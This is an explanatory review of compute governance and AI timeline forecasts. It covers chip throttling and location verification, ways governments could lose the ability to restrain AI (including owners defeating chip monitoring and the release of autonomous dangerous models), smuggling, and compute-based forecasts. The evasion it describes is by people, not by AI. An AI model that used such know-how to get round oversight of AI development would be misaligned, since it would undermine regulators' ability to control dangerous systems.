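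In the prefill tests, the restrictions took full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or at most 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds for the slowest, which seems to be a unit error. Each restriction adds fewer than 11,000 one-bit storage cells, a negligible amount for a GPU. Five of the six programs unrelated to language models lost much less speed. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on the same memory.

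The simulation shows that throttling could be quick and add little overhead, but it does not cover the decision to throttle. Ma and Forzani leave that decision to a separate detector or an outside authority, so they give no false-alarm rate. An owner with spare chips could also recover the lost output by running more copies of the model, though each copy would still be slow.

### Which mechanisms are ready?

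Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives seven of them.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Cost or time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Usable now | Companies already keep them | Do not cover privately owned chips |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Many staff | Cannot be continuous |
| Location from signal delay | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years | Relayed signals |
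| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Owners could alter today's counters |
| Signed training records | Needs research | No estimate | No secure, efficient procedure yet |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Several years for strong security | Everything depends on one processor |
| Joint approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative | No prototype | A party may not respond |

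Nvidia's software has since moved location checks closer to routine use. Ansari's estimate of the cost of these checks is well below Avellar and Grunewald's, even though both draw on the same IAPS report. The higher estimate is therefore safer for planning.

According to Ansari, the mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, other than inspections, are the least developed. Ansari thinks the hardware can be breakable as long as cheating costs companies more than complying and tampering by a government leaves evidence. A well-equipped state could probably defeat the protections on a few chips in a laboratory, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is more worrying because it could affect every chip in a production run.

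### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. The paper assumes they would restrain it by banning training above a compute threshold, moving large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restricting research that would make the threshold useless. It identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to do this and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

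| Barnett's rating | Changes |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; states lack the will to enforce rules |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips become untraceable; chip production spreads; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training gets cheaper; new methods bypass thresholds; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, publishes it, or releases one that can run autonomously |

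Untracked chips may already be a serious problem. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work, together they could do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, three times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, although the chips are not all in one place. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

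Kondi did this using Chinese government records, which suggests that a Chinese government willing to join an agreement could find many of these chips itself. Barnett's system requires China's cooperation anyway, and the paper rates a refusal to cooperate as reversible. Smuggled chips may therefore be easier to recover than the "difficult" rating implies, unless the government is hiding them.

The spread of chip production is a danger that develops more slowly. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make chips and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

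The "almost impossible" rating for reductions in training compute is fair in one sense, because published methods can't be withdrawn. But the rating doesn't cover how soon those reductions would matter. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and a hidden group of 1,000 chips can do 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. If software progress cuts the compute needed tenfold each year, the group could train such a model in about two and a half years. It would take about five years if the yearly cut were threefold, and about eight if it were twofold. It could take longer still if the best new methods help mainly in very large runs, as Gundlach's experiments suggest.

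The argument about dangerous models is strongest once the weights are public, because anyone with a few GPUs may then be able to run the model. If the model exists only inside one company, inspectors could still monitor that company's data centres, although nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett recommends such monitoring but warns that someone may already have taken a copy. Restraint is therefore much harder after a dangerous model has been developed, but sometimes still possible.

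Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return, and the ratings are reasoned judgments rather than measurements. Barnett concludes that governments should act early. This is a good argument for cheap measures that are useful whether the deadline is near or far, such as a register of chips and research on monitoring, but a weaker one for expensive measures. Barnett also suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and having them rent from large data centres, which would make chips easier to track but give cloud companies more power.

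### Objections to monitoring

Monitoring could expose trade secrets or help a government spy on its citizens. A timing check reveals little beyond a chip's rough location, and flexHEGs could confirm that a developer obeyed a limit without disclosing the details. Ansari still sees a trade-off, because stronger proof generally requires disclosing more information.

Critics also fear that whoever controls the mechanism could switch off other people's chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch or a geofence, which limits where a chip works. This is a good defence of the bill but not of flexHEGs or licences, which could stop a chip from working. For those, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. That would make abuse harder, though countries without chip factories might still depend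 on rules written by others.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that tracking chips would give hackers more places to get in. This is a serious concern because researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in the protected modes of ordinary processors. Open designs and independent testing would reduce the risk, and a mechanism that only reports a chip's location can do less damage if it fails than one that can shut the chip down.

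Foreign governments may suspect a deliberate back door, particularly in American chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the parts together, or that each side supplies its own guarantee processor and the device locks if the two disagree. Inspectors could also test one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a factory had altered 1,000 of them, the chance of picking at least one would be:

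1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The inspectors would then have to recognise the alteration, which may be harder than finding the device.

New hardware also takes years to arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop. Devices attached to existing chips could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Rapid growth in the number of chips makes replacement easier. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, today's chips will make up only 16% of it in two years and 6% in three. But almost all of them will still exist, and their share would fall more slowly if an agreement slowed chip production.

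### Could anyone verify a slowdown now?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). One would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

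Inspectors could check such a wait within one country without new chip features, if the law let them work inside the companies. They could read records of computing jobs, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Existing chip monitoring would add little, because it cannot distinguish code an AI agent is writing for the next model from code it is writing for a customer's website.

An agreement between rivals such as the United States and China is harder to verify. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal large data centres, and timing checks and visits can confirm that declared chips are still there. None of these methods reliably shows whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. The surest method available now, which Barnett describes as a last resort, is for each country to switch off or disconnect its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would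 cut off everyone using AI that runs on those chips, so governments would be more likely to accept it at some sites or for a few weeks than at every site for years.

A fixed compute limit could work for a short slowdown. Even if software progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, the reduction over three months is only a factor of 1.8. Barnett thinks that a slowdown lasting more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research, and compliance with those is harder to verify than the location of a chip.

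Better verification would also give each side more reason to keep its promise. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement can hold if three conditions are met. A country that cheats must have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, both sides must see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and neither may think that winning is much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. As a rough check, if losing and catastrophe both count as zero and keeping the agreement counts as 1, cheating is worth:

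0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Cheating and complying are then about equally attractive. If faster detection cut the cheater's chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.68. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test verification methods before an international agreement depends on them. On 18 November, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The March version would give officials up to a year after it became law to require security mechanisms on exported chips. It would also let them choose "periodic" inspections instead of timing checks. Rehman warns that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

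## Forecasts built on computing power and how they have fared

More secure monitoring chips would take at least two years to develop, so whether they would be ready in time depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Many forecasts of that date are based on computing power, because it is easier to measure and project than scientific insight.

A compute-based forecast has three steps. The forecaster estimates how much training compute a capability requires, projects how much the largest training run will use each year, and finds when the two figures meet:

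years to wait = log(compute required ÷ compute used today) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Suppose the largest run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP and the forecaster thinks the capability requires 10³⁰. The table shows the wait if that estimate is right, ten times too high, or ten times too low.

| True requirement (FLOP) | Wait if compute grows 5× a year | Wait if it grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 2.9 years | 11.4 years |
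| 10³⁰ | 4.3 years | 17 years |
| 10³¹ | 5.7 years | 22.7 years |

A tenfold error moves the date by about 17 months when compute grows quickly and by nearly six years when it grows slowly.

Software progress makes the date less sensitive to hardware. If better algorithms also cut the requirement threefold every year, effective compute grows 15× a year with faster hardware growth and 4.5× with slower, closing the thousandfold gap in 2.6 or 4.6 years. Slower hardware growth then delays the date by two years instead of almost 13. This assumes that software would keep improving at the same pace with fewer new chips, and forecasters disagree about that more than about the chips.

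### Early extrapolations

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a human brain performs per second. They then used Moore's law, the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years, to predict when computers would match it. Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

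Moravec's first date was wrong. It is too early to judge the others, but the AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. Some of that record may be luck, because the method compares a working brain with a working computer and leaves out training. If researchers had needed another 30 years to find a good way to train large networks, the hardware projection would have been just as accurate, but the date would have been badly wrong.

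OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5× a year. OpenAI said the trend might continue but did not firmly predict that it would. If it had continued from 2020 to 2025, training compute would have grown about 200,000-fold. It grew about 3,000-fold instead, at the 5× a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Existing chip production can supply a laboratory expanding from eight GPUs to 8,000, but not one expanding from 100,000 to 100 million.

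### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train a human-level AI with the algorithms of the time. She took reference points, or anchors, from biology. One was the computation performed by all animal brains during evolution. Others started from the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. Her median estimate was about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, roughly a trillion times what GPT-3 had used. Combining this with her projections of spending, chip prices and software gave a median date of about 2050.

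The inputs to these forecasts can now be checked, even though the final date can't. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with later figures from Epoch AI. The expected figure for physical compute follows from the other two expected figures.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
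| Software efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Over six years, the difference between growth of 3.6× and 10.7× a year compounds to a factor of about 700. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices, which looked most speculative in 2020, were close.

Cotra took her software estimate mainly from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers could not directly improve a system they could not yet train. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching an old image classifier was an easy task with few gains left, while frontier AI had much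 more room to improve.

The report was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values for software progress and the fall in chip prices when both were very uncertain.

Even the corrected software figure may be too low. A simple version of the calculation, with constant growth from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, gives these dates:

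- at 3.6× a year: about 2042
- at 10.7× a year: about 2032
- at 50× a year, which combines 5× for compute with Ho's best guess of 10× for software: about 2027

The calculation leaves out much of Cotra's model, and 10³⁵ FLOP is a guess, so these dates are not forecasts. But the 15-year range comes almost entirely from disagreement about software.

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, and compute has remained a fairly good predictor of progress. He also said that Cotra's date was too late, and most forecasters have since moved their own dates earlier.

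### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model added feedback to Cotra's framework. As AI improves, investors pay for larger training runs, and AI systems take over part of the research on software and chips. Davidson estimated that AI able to do every human job would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them by economic value. The model put the median date for human-level AI at 2043 and the time to go from 20% to 100% at about three years.

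Davidson's model included a "wake-up" date, after which investment would grow as fast as munitions spending in a war. Davidson guessed 2034, but the rush to buy AI chips began in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth figures, and the predicted date for human-level AI moved to about 2030.

The prediction of a three-year transition is harder to score, because there is no agreed test for when AI could do 20% of jobs, but faster growth has made it easier to believe. At 3.6× a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about seven years, so AI's help with research would have to save four years for the prediction to hold. At 10.7× a year, the same increase takes less than four years without any help from AI.

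Davidson got this result even though his model includes bottlenecks. He set the elasticity of substitution at about 0.67, low enough for a shortage of one input to hold back the rest. Astral Codex Ten tried other settings in the public version of the model and found that most of them changed the date but left the acceleration in place. The exceptions were very severe bottlenecks, a very large penalty for having many researchers work at once, and a preset that combined many conservative assumptions.

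### Will hardware growth slow down?

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether electricity, chip production, data or delays inside data centres would stop training runs from growing, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grew 5× a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level in the spring of 2029. The study estimated what companies could build, which may be more than anyone will pay for.

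A year later, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. It estimated that the time from planning a project to using it increases with the size of the investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
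| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors who are unsure of the returns will probably expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. If every tenfold increase adds a year to the lead time, each round of results will take longer to arrive. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing hardware in 2025, and that total was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

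The effect could be much smaller. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Training compute could also keep growing at 5× a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI's spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, published in autumn 2026, showed no sign of a slowdown. But the forecast mostly concerns projects larger than any that existed then, and the fall in AI shares may still make investors more cautious.

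*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov, makes the stronger claim that companies can't keep increasing their budgets at the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. It also predicts that natural text for training will run out at around the same time, and that it would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pre-training compute.

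The arithmetic is sound if budgets stop growing. If only cheaper hardware contributes, a thousandfold increase takes 17 years at the recent rate of 1.49× a year, and about 25 at the slower rate of the past 15 years. Starting from 2029, the increase would be complete between 2046 and 2054. The weak point is the condition about commercial success. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in one quarter does not justify the spending it has promised, but it is far more than a failed product would earn.

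A slowdown in compute would delay new capabilities most if software progress slowed along with it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it would, because researchers need compute to test ideas. It forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

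From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months. Under the formula, if compute growth fell from 5× to 1.5× a year, the doubling time would rise to about 28 months. Progress from day-long tasks to tasks that take a month of working days would then take ten years instead of two and a half. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the paper finds the longest delays for the most demanding milestones, since AI would reach the easier ones before the slowdown had much effect.

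Recent results do not fit a fixed ratio between growth in training compute and growth in time horizons. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, but growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Either compute for experiments has grown faster than usual, or AI is doing enough research to change the relationship.

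### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project believes AI's own research explains most of the change. Its model includes growth in compute, but software provides most of the progress in most of its simulations. The group estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from trends in what AI systems can do, rather than from comparisons with the brain. It first used time horizons, and in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added revenue and a measure they preferred, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

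Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They started from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which credited AI with 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, and estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

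All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
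|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |

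The five methods agree fairly well, but they draw on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so together they provide less evidence than five independent forecasts would. The February date is the weakest because it comes from the small minority of simulations that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model, and some of those may have matched for the wrong reason. The dates became later when Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations that also showed a 1.2× speed-up in May 2026. They also say they rushed to publish and have not established why their earlier model was wrong.

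The group's record is mixed. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By their November estimate, however, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

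### Why other forecasters expect a longer wait

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic has probably given its more productive researchers extra chips for experiments. Tadepalli expects that the extra chips contributed about as much as AI did.

Tadepalli also distrusts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute rather than go back to GPT-5.2, an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. These figures leave out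 the benefit of GPT-5.2 itself, so Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is larger, but not much larger.

Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier is another reason for doubt, because its reported research automation looks less dramatic than Anthropic's. If automated research already determined which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. And an AI that excels at AI research may still lack the data to master other fields, where experience takes longer to collect.

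Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil traced the difference to whether better AI can keep improving AI research for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of compute, which is also the question behind the dispute over the elasticity of substitution. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it can.

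The forecasts therefore depend on hardware in very different ways:

| Forecast | Role of future hardware growth | Role of observed AI research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on scaling to 2030 | Nearly everything | None |
| Epoch AI on lead times | Nearly everything | None, though automation could shorten construction |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Large, alongside limits on data | None |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Large, because software progress depends on it | None |
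| Lifland and colleagues | Small before 2028 | Very large |
| Erdil | Larger, because existing chips may not be enough | Limited |

A shortage of new chips in 2029 would make little difference to Kokotajlo's forecast, since the decisive events would already have happened on hardware that companies own or have ordered. The same shortage could add years to a forecast like Erdil's. Likewise, restricting chip production would do little to prevent a software explosion in 2027, but it could matter a great deal if AI progress still depends on more hardware in the 2030s.

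### Using the forecasts in a safety assessment

A single date is a poor basis for safety planning when one wrong input can move it by decades. Assessors should instead describe several scenarios, state the compute assumption behind each, and record in advance what would make each more or less likely. The signs below are examples, and an assessor could choose different numbers.

| Scenario | More likely if | Less likely if |
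|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates on existing chips in 2027–2028 | A second developer speeds up as much as Anthropic while its experimental compute stays on trend | The speed-up fades when experimental compute stops growing |
| Hardware keeps driving fast progress until about 2030 | Orders for chips and electricity for 2028–2029 keep rising | Developers cancel large sites, or the biggest training run grows less than 2× in a year |
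| Progress slows from about 2029 | AI revenue stalls and budgets level off | Time horizons keep doubling every few months after training compute has slowed |

The most useful missing evidence concerns the first row. Developers could provide it by reporting, even if only confidentially to a regulator, how much compute their experiments use and how quickly their models improve. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether faster progress comes from a software explosion or from buying more chips.

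Writing down the signs in advance also guards against overreacting to each new forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The group's previous large change, in December 2025, had pushed its forecasts three to five years later, mostly because its members had improved their model rather than because of new evidence about AI.

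Each scenario leaves time for different precautions. A monitoring chip that takes two years to develop would be too late for the first scenario but could be ready for the third. Outside inspectors, whistleblower protections and limits on what AI agents may do inside a company could be in place within months. Erdil's 20% is high enough to justify starting on those measures.
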